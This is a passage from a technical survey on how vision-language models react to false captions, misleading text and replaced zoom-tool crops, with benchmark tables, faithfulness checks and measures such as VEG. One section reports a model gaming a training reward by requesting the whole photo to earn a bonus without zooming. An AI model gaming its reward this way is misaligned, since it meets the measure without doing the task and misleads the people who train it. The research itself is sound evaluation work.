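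Models followed the text more often when they were confident of the text-only answer and unsure of the image-only one. This may be why the ratio varied so much with the kind of question. Claude Sonnet's was 3.21% on documents and 29.14% on maths. The order of the prompt also mattered, and Phi-3.5 followed the text more when the text came before the image. Instructions had little effect. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average ratio only from 16.8% to 14.2%.

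Newer models have replaced all ten, and some of the newer ones mostly don't choose between the photo and the caption. *CLASH* (Popordanoska, Li and Blaschko, 2025) changed one object or attribute in a photo's caption, such as "snowboarder" to "skier", and asked models about the changed detail. The 1,289 test questions had four options: the photo's answer, the caption's answer, an answer found in neither, and a statement that the information conflicts.

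| Model | Reports a conflict | Photo's answer | Caption's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.5% | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 86.8% | 1.1% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 13.6% | 69.6% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 7.5% | 75.0% | 15.6% |
| InternVL 1.5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 52.4% |

The text preference ratio is misleading for these figures. It divides the caption's share by the sum of the photo's and caption's shares, which gives 91% for GPT-5 and 15% for GPT-4.1 Mini. This makes GPT-5 look far more biased towards text, even though it gave the caption's answer slightly less often than GPT-4.1 Mini. When the receiver can report a conflict, testers should publish all the shares instead of this ratio.

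Offering the fourth option may prompt models to look for a conflict, so they might report fewer conflicts in an ordinary pipeline. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also have successors now, so the table is a better guide to how much models differ than to how current models behave.

### Wrong captions and written reasoning

Many recent vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can see whether a false caption appears in the reasoning, the answer or both. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs such as correct answers. The questions were mostly about counting and spatial relations. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and turned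 it into a caption. For a question about the number of chairs, the caption might be "This is an image with five chairs."

Wrong captions lowered accuracy substantially. Two controls suggest that the captions' content caused the drop. The uninformative caption "This is an image." left accuracy about the same, and captions containing the right answer raised it.

The researchers also tried adding a disclaimer that the caption might be wrong. This recovered some of the accuracy lost with wrong captions but removed some of the gain from correct ones. The disclaimer evidently made the models rely less on captions in general, without making them much better at distinguishing correct captions from wrong ones.

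Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on these questions, but not how often models switched to the caption's answer. The closest measure comes from a different task, in which models draw a box around a described object. The added sentence said that "an object" was on the opposite side of the image from the target. For seven open models, the box moved in the stated direction in 26% to 70% of cases.

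Most of those rates are hard to interpret. Any movement in the stated direction counts, however small, so random jitter alone could produce a rate of up to about half. The sentence might also be true of some other object. Only Video-R1, at 70%, was clearly above half. The overlap between its boxes and the correct ones fell by 52%. In one case it drew a box over much of the right half of the image, although the girl it was supposed to find was on the left.

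The study also used another language model to judge whether each answer agreed with the reasoning before it. It calls an output faithful if the two agree, which is weaker than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition because the reasoning could agree with the answer without having produced it. With wrong captions, roughly 10–15% of outputs were correct but unfaithful. In one example, the reasoning followed the caption's claim that some shelves were closest to the camera, but the final answer, "books", was correct.

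A caption can therefore change what a model writes without changing its answer. Someone who read only the reasoning would overestimate the caption's influence on these outputs, yet they count as uninfluenced in the follow rate. The 10–15% may be slightly too high, because the judge labeled more outputs inconsistent than human annotators did in a separate check. Of 600 outputs, none from the wrong-caption condition, the judge labeled 34.7% inconsistent, while a majority of annotators did so for 29.2%.

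Among the remaining outputs, most wrong answers were consistent with their reasoning, apparently because the models had accepted the caption as true. The reasoning for most correct answers never mentioned the caption. The models had apparently described the scene from the image without using the caption, so these answers don't show that they had detected the conflict and resolved it.

Four closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least. They often detected the conflict between the caption and the image but didn't resolve it consistently. One model reinterpreted a cooler as a "bucket" to make the image fit the caption.

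### Text that favours one wrong option

A false caption can contradict the photo without pointing to any of the available answers. In *When Helpful Text Hurts*, Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of contradicting the photo from the effect of pointing to an answer. They used multiple-choice questions and changed only the text that accompanied the image, question and options. In one question about what some boys are doing in the sand, the options are building castles, tunneling, fighting and eating. The table summarises the text that the model received in each condition and gives the accuracy of InternVL3.5-4B on the full set of 1,000 questions from A-OKVQA.

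| Type of text | Content in the example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 82.8% |
| Faithful | The boys are building something out of sand | 92.4% |
| Off-question | The weather, seabirds and a distant umbrella | 83.0% |
| Contradictory | The boys are flying a kite | 81.9% |
| Option-redirecting | The boys are wrestling and shoving each other | 46.6% |
| Irrelevant | A sentence about Wikipedia articles | 82.4% |

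The kite and the wrestling are both false, but only the wrestling matches an option ("fighting"). Texts that described a wrong option without using its wording caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B chose the targeted option on 46.8% of the questions, and those choices made up 88% of its errors. General confusion would have spread the errors more evenly over the wrong options.

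Six open models chose the targeted option in 14.3% to 63.8% of their answers across four datasets. This follow rate includes questions on which the model would have chosen that option anyway. Compared with no text, accuracy fell most for InternVL3.5-8B on ScienceQA, by 54.0 points. The texts there are explanations averaging more than 50 tokens, so following one is more like accepting an argument than reading a caption.

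Some of the difference between the effects of contradictory and option-redirecting text may come from the extra detail in the redirecting text. Le and colleagues matched the length of the redirecting text to that of the faithful text, but the contradictory text was much shorter, at about 6 tokens against 13 on A-OKVQA.

Still, the result suggests that on a multiple-choice question, the edited value should match one of the options. If a tester changes "red mug" to "blue mug" and "blue" isn't an option, the model can't choose it even if it relies on the caption.

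### Captions that the model wrote itself

Even unedited captions can lower accuracy. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) asked vision-language models to describe an image in detail, then gave each model its own description along with the image and a question. On HallusionBench, a set of questions about illusions and misleading images, adding the description lowered the accuracy of a reasoning-trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 61.19% to 51.31%, and that of InternVL3-8B from 66.71% to 59.88%. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, the accuracy of the four models they tested changed by at most 1.4 points.

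To find out when captions help, Li and Zhang took a set of everyday photos and paired each with two questions, one about the whole scene, such as its layout or main objects, and one about an object covering less than 5% of the image. Both questions came with the same photo and caption, so any difference in the caption's effect had to come from the question. For the reasoning-trained model, they also replaced the caption with three other texts of the same length.

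| Added text | Whole-scene questions | Detail questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 68.0% |
| Neutral filler | 63.2% | 66.4% |
| Caption of another image | 62.8% | 65.3% |
| Own caption, words shuffled | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Own caption | 67.4% | 58.4% |

The filler controls for extra length, and the other image's caption controls for the effect of any fluent description. The shuffled caption keeps the words but not the sentences. Each of these lowered accuracy on detail questions by less than 3 points, while the real caption lowered it by 9.6. Only the real caption helped with questions about the whole scene. The effects therefore come mainly from the caption's meaning in relation to the image it describes.

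Li and Zhang also found that, with a caption added, each model gave wrong answers to between 14.4% and 20.9% of the detail questions it had answered correctly without one.

They trace this to a shift in the models' attention. In the standard Qwen2.5-VL-3B, adding a caption reduced the image's share of attention at the answer step from 58.0% to 43.5%, while the caption received 26.1%. Within the image, the share going to the object in question fell by 16.9 points for detail questions and 4.5 points for whole-scene questions.

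They then shifted attention at the answer step away from the caption and back to the image. Accuracy on detail questions rose steadily and recovered much of the loss, while accuracy on whole-scene questions hardly changed. This is good evidence that attention to the caption contributes to the errors. It doesn't establish that the loss of attention to the image causes them, because reducing attention to the caption also reduces the influence of its content.

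The effect also depends on coverage, meaning whether the caption mentions what the question asks about. One of the paper's examples pairs a question about the colour of a milk jug's cap with a caption that never mentions the cap. The table shows how much adding a caption changes accuracy, as a range over four models.

| Question | Caption mentions the object or content | Caption omits it |
|---|---|---|
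| Whole scene | +5.9 to +7.4 points | −4.8 to −6.9 points |
| Detail | +5.4 to +6.9 points | −10.0 to −14.5 points |

Captions helped with both kinds of question when they covered the subject of the question and hurt when they didn't. Detail questions did worse overall because captions usually leave out small objects. The harm from these omissions is surprising if we think of a caption as optional extra information, since a caption that doesn't mention a person's cap gives the model no reason to change its answer about the cap's colour.

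Li and Zhang did not assign coverage at random, so the objects that captions omit may differ in other ways from those they mention. An interface edit could test the explanation directly by adding "with a green cap", or just "with a cap", to the caption and changing nothing else. Li and Zhang also measured coverage on everyday photos, not on HallusionBench, so their explanation of the ten-point fall there, that harm to detail questions outweighed help on the others, is plausible but untested. Another possible cause is that the models captioned some of the illusions incorrectly.

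GEASS itself is a method for limiting the harm. It runs the model with and without the caption and combines the scores for each possible answer:

$$z_{final} = z_{clean} + \alpha w\,(z_{cap} - z_{clean})$$

Here $z_{clean}$ and $z_{cap}$ are the scores without and with the caption, and the two weights are

$$\alpha = \sigma(-10(c - 0.5)), \qquad w = \sigma(5r - 2(1-a)c)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ is the probability that the model gives to its preferred answer without the caption. The quantity $r$ is the proportion by which the caption reduces the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, and $a$ is 1 if the two runs prefer the same answer and 0 if not. With $c = 0.3$, $\alpha$ is 0.88, so the caption can have a large effect. With $c = 0.9$, it is 0.02 and the caption hardly matters. This raised the reasoning-trained model's score on HallusionBench to 64.77%, above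 its score without captions.

A receiver like this would almost never follow an edited caption about something it could see clearly, but might often follow one about something it couldn't. A single follow rate would hide that pattern, so it helps to report separate rates for questions the model was sure and unsure about without the caption. The method also protects only partly against false captions, because a confident false statement can reduce the model's uncertainty just as a true one can.

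### Text can be sufficient and still secondary

Removing the photo and seeing whether a model can still answer can be a misleading test of whether it uses captions. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) shows why. It studies how information from an image reaches the answer in Qwen3-VL-4B and other open models. These models keep an internal state for each part of the image and each word of the question. The states of the question's words can absorb information from the image, so the model can read that information from either set of states.

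To find out which it reads, the researchers ran the model on two images with the same question but different answers. They copied the states of the question's words from the second run into the first, at every layer, and checked which image the answer matched. In a further experiment they replaced the image with random noise and supplied the question's states from a run with the real image. The results for natural photos were:

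| Task | Real photo present: answer follows the copied states | Noise instead of photo: correct answer from the copied states |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 3.3% | 81.9% |
| Relation between two objects | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Position of one object | 89.9% | 95.8% |

For object recognition, the question's states were enough to produce the right answer about four times in five. But the model almost always used the photo instead when it was available, so the noise experiment revealed a backup route that the model normally doesn't use.

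Blocking a route can be just as misleading. When the researchers prevented the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the image, accuracy on object recognition didn't fall, even though the model normally uses this route for that task. The information went through the question's states instead.

These "text" states belong to the words of the question, not a caption, so the percentages don't measure how often models use captions. The same reasoning still applies to captions. If a model can answer from the caption when the photo is blanked, the caption is sufficient. The text-only runs in *Words or Vision* also measure sufficiency. Neither test shows that the caption produces the answer when the photo is there.

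Listing the possible answers in the prompt made the model rely much more on the question's states to recognize objects, without reducing accuracy. Follow rates from multiple-choice tests may therefore not apply to a pipeline that asks open questions.

The pathways might also explain an odd result in Li and Zhang's attention experiment. If captions help with whole-scene questions, turning down attention to the caption should have removed some of that help, but it hardly did. Perhaps the useful information had passed from the caption into the question's states before the answer step. Neither study tested this.

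### What the follow rate measures here

When the answering model sees both the caption and the image, the follow rate measures how often its answer follows the caption rather than the image when the two disagree. This may differ from how much the model relies on captions when the two agree.

Two models in the study by Le and colleagues benefited about equally from accurate text, but one followed misleading text much more often. On ScienceQA, adding accurate text removed 81% of Qwen3-VL-4B's errors and 85% of InternVL3.5-4B's, after subtracting the new errors it caused. Misleading text drew Qwen3-VL-4B to the targeted option on 41.0% of questions and InternVL3.5-4B on 63.8%. Judging by the follow rate alone, we would have concluded that InternVL3.5-4B made much more use of the text.

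A low follow rate also doesn't prove that the model is ignoring the caption. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 1,000 examples that included matched, corrupted and irrelevant text. Corrupted text then lowered its VQAv2 accuracy by only 1.5 points, compared with 34.7 before fine-tuning. Matched text still raised accuracy by 2.8 points, down from 7.3, so the model was still using text, though it had become much less responsive to it.

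A high follow rate is also ambiguous, because the model might trust the caption more than the photo or might have lost track of which source the information came from. In *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026) gave 11 open models an image with an unrelated caption and asked what was in one or the other. They scored each model by how often it described the requested source minus how often it described the other one. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to the maximum of 1, while many smaller models often described the wrong source.

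The larger models can evidently tell the image and the caption apart, at least when the caption describes a completely different scene. This may be harder when only one word of the caption has changed. A tester can check by also asking, for each edited case, what colour the mug is in the photo and what colour it is according to the caption. If a model correctly answers "red" and "blue" but says "blue" when asked simply for the mug's colour, it probably gave the caption priority. If it gets either of the first two questions wrong, it may have failed to see the mug properly or mixed up the sources.

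To learn about ordinary runs, the tester also needs conditions in which the caption and photo don't conflict. The simplest comparison is between the accurate caption and no caption, with the photo present in both. Deleting only the colour from the caption changes less, but the result is harder to interpret. The coverage results suggest that a caption that omits the queried detail can be worse than none, so accuracy may fall because the remaining text distracted the model rather than because the model had been relying on the word "red".

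Blurring the photo makes the model depend more on the caption, but may bring in a backup route.

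## Replacing the image crops that a zoom tool returns

Some vision-language models can zoom in on part of an image while they reason. Suppose a model is asked what a kitchen worker's glove is made of, and the glove is tiny in the photo. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and then a tool call with the coordinates of a box around the glove. A program cuts out that area and adds the enlarged crop to the model's context. The model can then request another crop or answer.

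People usually credit any gain in accuracy from a zoom tool to the extra detail in the crops. If that is right, each crop is a message that informs the answer. The message is an image instead of text, and the same model both sends it (by choosing the box) and receives it. The model can still see the whole photo, so it could answer directly from that. Its reasoning and the coordinates of the box also stay in its context and could affect the answer whatever the crop shows.

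Unlike changing "red" to "blue" in a caption, replacing a crop of a glove with a patch of wall doesn't imply a particular new answer. Researchers who replace crops therefore check whether accuracy falls, rather than measuring a follow rate (how often the answer changes to match the edit).

The method also works for a tool that extracts text from an image. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) suggest replacing its output with text from another part of the image or with nothing. A tester could also change a single price or date, which would imply a specific new answer.

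### False crops and false reasoning

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan et al., 2025) compares false crops with false text in DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two 7B models that other groups trained to zoom. The questions came from V* Bench, which covers small objects in high-resolution photos, and HR-Bench, which has 4K and 8K versions.

To make the false crops, they moved and resized the model's box at random until it barely overlapped the original, and left the reasoning unchanged. To make the false text, they left the crops unchanged and had GPT-4o insert one mistake into the reasoning. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

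| Model | Benchmark | False crops | False text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V* | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V* | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | −0.55 | −3.16 |

All six text effects were statistically significant, but none of the crop effects were. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the crops.

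The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between images and text. GPT-4o was told to plant a mistake that matched one of the wrong options, whereas a false crop doesn't favour any option. Le and colleagues found that false text did little harm unless it pointed to a wrong option, so part of the difference may come from whether the edits pointed to one.

Many of the original crops were also uninformative. GPT-4o answered 59.4% of the V* questions correctly when given only DeepEyes's crops, and 41.0% when given only Pixel-Reasoner's. The models themselves answered 89.0% and 87.4% correctly, so they must often have found the answer elsewhere. Replacing one uninformative crop with another would probably change little.

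Some false crops may have shown the right object. The researchers measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and kept it below a limit such as 0.1. A box more than ten times as large as the original could contain all of it and still meet that limit. But replacing the crops with random noise, or masking the relevant object, also had very small effects on both models, so this loophole can't explain the whole result.

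### Accuracy with and without the tool

Wang and colleagues tested six open models in three ways: removing the tool, corrupting every crop in a run, and replacing a single crop. To remove the tool, they gave the same model a prompt that doesn't mention zooming. The table gives accuracy on V* and the results of corrupting every crop.

| Model | No tool | Real crops | Random crops | Runs that hit the call limit with random crops |
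|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |

Five of the six models scored higher on V* with the zoom tool than without it, by 3.0 to 6.9 points. Results on the other four benchmarks ranged from a gain of 21.3 points for Mini-o3 on VisualProbe to a loss of 3.7 points for Qwen3-VL-8B on MME-RealWorld-Lite. These differences don't show what the crops contributed, because the no-tool runs also lack the tool calls and use a different prompt.

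### Corrupting every crop in a run

At the second level, the researchers replace each crop the model requests with one of the same shape from a random place in the photo. The model then continues freely, so it can react by requesting more crops.

Wang and colleagues also considered replaying the original run with different crops, but rejected the idea because the model's later reasoning often describes what it saw in earlier crops. If the model has written that the glove looks like rubber, replacing the crop doesn't remove that information. Replaying only the box coordinates avoids this problem but stops the model from adapting its next request to the false crop.

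They preferred random crops to noise or blank images because random crops still look like something the tool might return. A random crop comes from the same photo and has ordinary colours and textures, so the model is less likely to react merely because the input looks strange. Hooker and colleagues had the same concern about blanking out pixels.

The choice of replacement made a large difference for some models. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 30.4% with random crops and 28.8% with noise, but 61.8% with black rectangles. In one run, it treated the black rectangle as a technical fault and answered from the original photo. A tester who used only black rectangles would have measured a drop of 29 points instead of 61. Mini-o3 showed the opposite pattern, falling to 13.6% with black rectangles, so they aren't always the milder test.

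Random crops are still off-distribution, because zooming in on a glove wouldn't normally return a piece of wall. Mini-o3 and the two Qwen models often generated text about the mismatch and called the zoom tool again. On V*, Mini-o3's average number of calls per question rose from 2.1 to 9.1.

DeepEyes went from 83.3% to 83.8%, a difference of one question out of 191. In the glove example, with noise in place of the crop, its response described the glove as "indeed" made of a flexible material like rubber and didn't mention the noise. Thyme's small drop is less informative because it made only about one call per ten questions, so its crops could rarely affect its answers.

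### What the forced-answer control removes

Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6% when it received random crops. This drop combines the loss of useful evidence with the disruption caused by repeated searching, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much Mini-o3 relies on its crops. With random crops, 84.8% of its runs hit the limit of 12 calls, and a run that ends without an answer counts as wrong. Some of the runs that hit the limit must have given an answer anyway, because accuracy couldn't otherwise have exceeded 15.2%.

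To partly separate these, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on V*, but when a run hit the limit, they told the model that it had no more calls and had to answer. Accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6% for Mini-o3, from 30.4% to 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 38.2% to 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Missing answers had evidently caused most of the drop for the Qwen models but only a fifth of it for Mini-o3.

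The paper attributes the remaining drop to the models losing useful evidence, though it allows that other reactions may contribute. The scores without the tool suggest that these other reactions matter more. Mini-o3 scored 82.3% without any crops, so losing the real crops should lower its score by only about 5.5 points. But with false crops and a forced answer, it scored 45.7 points below that 82.3%. The same calculation for all three models divides the drop as follows, in percentage points.

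| Model | Total drop | Recovered by forcing an answer | Remaining shortfall below the no-tool score | Benefit of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 45.7 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 60.7 | 42.6 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 48.2 | 31.4 | 12.4 | 4.4 |

The division is rough, because a model that can request crops may process the whole photo less thoroughly than one without the tool. But false crops clearly do more than withhold evidence. They may mislead the model, or fill its context with irrelevant images and failed searches. Forcing the model to answer removes only the failures caused by giving no answer.

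### Visual Evidence Gain

At the third level, Wang and colleagues replace one crop and measure the model's preferences immediately, before it can start searching again. They stop the run, add the marker that normally comes before a final answer, and read the probabilities the model gives to options A, B, C and D. From these they calculate a probability gap:

$$g = P(\text{correct option}) - P(\text{most likely wrong option})$$

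The gap is close to 1 if the model is confident in the right answer, 0 if it rates the right answer and a wrong one equally likely, and close to −1 if it is confident in a wrong one.

They measure the gap before the tool call ($g_{before}$), after the call with the real crop ($g_{real}$), and after the same call with a random crop ($g_{false}$), averaging over three random crops. The increase from $g_{before}$ to $g_{real}$ isn't a good measure of what the crop contributes, because the call itself may also affect the answer. For example, writing out the coordinates may direct the model to the right part of the photo. The increase with a random crop shows how much the gap rises without the right visual content. Subtracting one increase from the other gives the Visual Evidence Gain, or VEG:

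$$VEG = (g_{real} - g_{before}) - (g_{false} - g_{before}) = g_{real} - g_{false}$$

The reasoning and the tool call are identical in both versions, so only the crop can cause a difference. VEG is a local estimate of Pearl's indirect effect, with a random crop as the baseline.

On V*, DeepEyes's gap rose by 0.412 on average with the real crop and by 0.359 with an irrelevant one:

$$VEG = 0.412 - 0.359 = 0.053$$

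About 87% of the increase would therefore have happened with a random crop. A before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of the zoomed content by a factor of nearly eight.

| Model | Increase with real crop | Increase with random crop | VEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

(Mini-o3's and Qwen3-VL-8B's figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding.)

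Wang and colleagues attribute the 0.359 increase to the tool call itself, which they call an action-induced shortcut. Part of the increase may instead come from the measurement. DeepEyes normally zooms once and then answers, so asking for its answer before the zoom interrupts it at an unusual point, where its probabilities may understate what it could already work out from the photo. Either way, the increase doesn't come from the content of the crop.

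VEG can also be negative, when the real crop makes a wrong answer more likely than a random crop would. For Qwen3-VL-8B, VEG averaged 0.28 in runs that ended with a correct answer and −0.20 in the others. The crops influenced the answer in both groups, but sometimes towards a wrong one. Averaging over all calls partly hides this influence because positive and negative values cancel.

VEG requires the model's probabilities, so outsiders can't calculate it for most closed models. It also measures only a crop's immediate effect, which may differ from the crop's effect on the answer after more reasoning.

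### When the model is already confident

A model can have a low VEG even if it uses its crops. If the gap is already 0.97 before the call, even a perfect crop can raise it by only 0.03. Wang and colleagues define a call as saturated if the gap before it is above 0.95. 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls were saturated, compared with 37% of DeepEyes's and 21% of Mini-o3's.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, this ceiling explains most of the calls with no effect. Its VEG averaged about zero for saturated calls and 0.55 for the rest. DeepEyes averaged only 0.10 even on unsaturated calls. Among unsaturated first calls, replacing the real crop with a random one made practically no difference in 73.5% of cases for DeepEyes, compared with 10.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

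The ceiling limits how much a real crop can help, but it doesn't force VEG to be zero, because a false crop could still greatly reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. On average, it didn't do so immediately. But when Qwen3-VL-8B could continue after a false crop, it often searched until it ran out of calls.

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort ordinary runs into four groups:

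- **No call:** the model never zooms.
- **Calling without looking:** the model was already saturated before its first call, or no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01.
- **Looking without planning:** at least one crop helped, but the model kept zooming after it was saturated or hit the call limit.
- **Calibrated:** at least one crop helped, and the model stopped in time.

| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
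|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The reasoning that models write before zooming gives some independent support for the grouping. The model wrote its final answer before the call in about 58% of the runs classed as calling without looking, compared with about 28% of calibrated runs.

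But "calling without looking" is a misleading name for some of these runs. It covers 70.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs, although false crops affected that model strongly, so it must have been using the crops. In many of these runs, it could already answer correctly without them. The rule only checks whether a crop helped, so the group also includes runs in which every crop pushed the model towards a wrong answer, even though a crop with a VEG of −0.5, for example, clearly had an effect.

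The paper's main conclusion is that a calibrated minority of runs produces most of the tool's benefit. On V*, calibrated runs account for 3.3 points of Mini-o3's 5.5-point gain and 3.5 of Qwen3-VL-4B's 4.4. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they contribute 7.6 points, more than the total gain of 6.9, because the other groups lost accuracy. The conclusion is partly true by definition, since a run can be calibrated only if a crop made the correct answer more likely. The group sizes are more informative because they show how rarely a call both helped and came at a sensible time.

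### Corrupted drawings in larger models

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, including closed ones, with a wider range of visual tools. A model can request a highlight, an auxiliary line, a label or a crop, and a separate image editor makes the change and returns the new image. The benchmark has 1,200 questions about diagrams, computer-generated 3D scenes and real-world situations. The researchers removed questions that a model could usually answer from a detailed caption.

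The study compared four conditions: reasoning in text only, requesting edits that are never carried out, receiving the edited pictures, and receiving corrupted pictures. For the corrupted pictures, the image editor was instructed to alter evidence that mattered to the question while keeping the picture natural. The models weren't told about the corruption. In one example, corrupted markers changed o3's count of objects from 2 to 5.

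| Model | Text only | Edits not carried out | Edited pictures | Corrupted pictures | Answers changed by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 52.0% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.5 did worse with edited pictures than with text alone, and worse still when the pictures were corrupted. Yan and colleagues use such results to distinguish usefulness from dependence. A model may depend on a picture that doesn't help it, so a model that performs no better with a tool isn't necessarily ignoring what the tool returns.

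Overall accuracy dropped by only 0.9 to 4.4 points, but the drop was much larger for some types of question than for others. In 3D scenes, corruption lowered accuracy by 5 points for GPT-5.5 and by 13 to 19.5 points for the other three models. These scenes make up only a sixth of the benchmark but account for about nine-tenths of the average drop. On the diagrams, accuracy hardly changed on average, and Qwen3-VL-32B's rose by 2 points.

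The last column of the table is a flip rate, which probably overstates the effect because some answers would change between runs even with uncorrupted images. The researchers don't report how many, but their other figures suggest that the share would be substantial. About 20% of answers switched between right and wrong when the runs in which the edits weren't carried out are compared with those that used edited images. The researchers also don't record the answer that each corrupted image implies, so we can't calculate a follow rate.

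The image editor often failed to make a good corruption. In an audit of 120 corrupted pictures, only 68 (56.7%) had no outright failure on any of five criteria, such as whether the picture was plausible and whether the change mattered to the question. Accuracy fell by 8.8 percentage points on those 68 cases and by 3.2 points on the 94 cases with at most one failure. Better corruptions may reveal more dependence on the crops, but the 8.8-point drop is a net loss of only six correct answers.

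### Rewarding crops that contain the answer

Liu and colleagues tried to make a model use its crops by changing its reward. In their method, SCCM (short for Sufficient-Component Cause Model), the reward for a response is

$$R = r_{acc} + r_{format} + 0.5\, r_s\, r_m$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer and the right format. The term $r_s$ is 1 if a separate vision-language model can answer the question from the crops alone, and 0 if not. The term $r_m$ favours small crops. It is the average amount of image data in the crops across a group of responses, divided by the amount in the current response's crops, with a maximum of 2. If a response's crops are sufficient and contain half the average amount of data, it earns a bonus of 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. A response with insufficient crops earns no bonus, however small they are.

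Without the size term, the model learned to request the whole photo, usually twice. These requests satisfied the separate model but did not zoom in on anything.

With the full reward, the crops improved considerably. GPT-4o could answer 75.9% of V* questions from them, compared with 41.0% from the crops of Pixel-Reasoner, the main baseline. False crops also had a larger effect on V*, lowering accuracy by 3.66 points instead of 1.64. This drop was statistically significant but amounts to a net loss of seven answers instead of three. The average effects were smaller and not significant on HR-Bench, and on V* when the researchers used noise or masks instead of false crops.

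The model also became more sensitive to false text, which now lowered its V* accuracy by 17.80 points instead of 8.20. False crops had about a fifth of the effect of false text both before and after, so there is no sign that the model shifted from relying on text to relying on images. The new crops also contained the answer more often, so replacing them removed more information and could have caused a larger drop in accuracy even if the model used its crops no more readily than before.

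### Hiding part of the input during training

In *How and What to Imagine?*, Yang, Sikarwar and colleagues (2026) instead partly blocked the direct route. They used models that can generate images as well as read them. The model sees two overlapping views of a room and a question, such as how many chairs there are in total. It draws an intermediate picture, such as a panorama joining the two views, and then answers.

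Ordinary training on worked examples taught the model to draw the panorama but apparently not to use it. The researchers' method, View Dropout (VDrop), shows the model both views while it draws but hides half of one view while it answers, so it can recover the hidden part only from its own drawing. The hiding starts after 500 training steps and becomes more frequent over the next 1,500, so that the model learns to draw before it has to depend on the drawing. At test time, the model sees both views in full.

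VDrop with panoramas raised the average accuracy of BAGEL, the study's main model, from 37.6% to 40.0% on five real-world benchmarks. A version trained to answer without drawing scored 35.1%. On questions similar to the training data, VDrop lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 84.0%.

To test whether the answers depended on the drawings, Yang and colleagues let each model draw its panorama and then blocked its access to the drawing while it answered. This barely affected the model with ordinary training but lowered the VDrop model's accuracy on three of four benchmarks. On one of them, MMSI-Bench, accuracy fell significantly only on measurement questions, by 10.1 points. Those questions require comparing the two views, which a panorama should make easier.

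This is good evidence that the VDrop model uses its drawing for some questions. But the researchers removed the drawing instead of editing it, so the result doesn't show whether an edit would change the answer predictably. A tester could add a chair to the panorama and check whether the model's count rises by one.

### Are outcome-only rewards to blame?

Both crop studies suggest that models neglect their crops because of the rewards used in reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on the final answer, a model that answers correctly gets the same reward whether or not it used the crop. Some training also gives a bonus for zooming, even if the crop is useless. Wang and colleagues present their version of this explanation as a hypothesis, and say that testing it would require training runs that differ only in the reward.

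Liu and colleagues did part of this by training the same starting model with different rewards. GPT-4o could answer 28.8% of V* questions from the crops when the reward covered only accuracy and format, 7.9% with a bonus for zooming, and 75.9% with SCCM. The reward therefore greatly affected the quality of the crops. But they don't report the false-crop test for the models trained with the simpler rewards, so the comparison doesn't show whether the reward changed how much the model's answers depended on the crops.

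Outcome-only rewards also can't fully explain why models neglect images. The BAGEL model that ignored its panoramas was fine-tuned without such a reward, on worked examples that each included a correct panorama and a correct answer. It could answer from the original views without using the panoramas.

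## Switching priorities in an agent's plan

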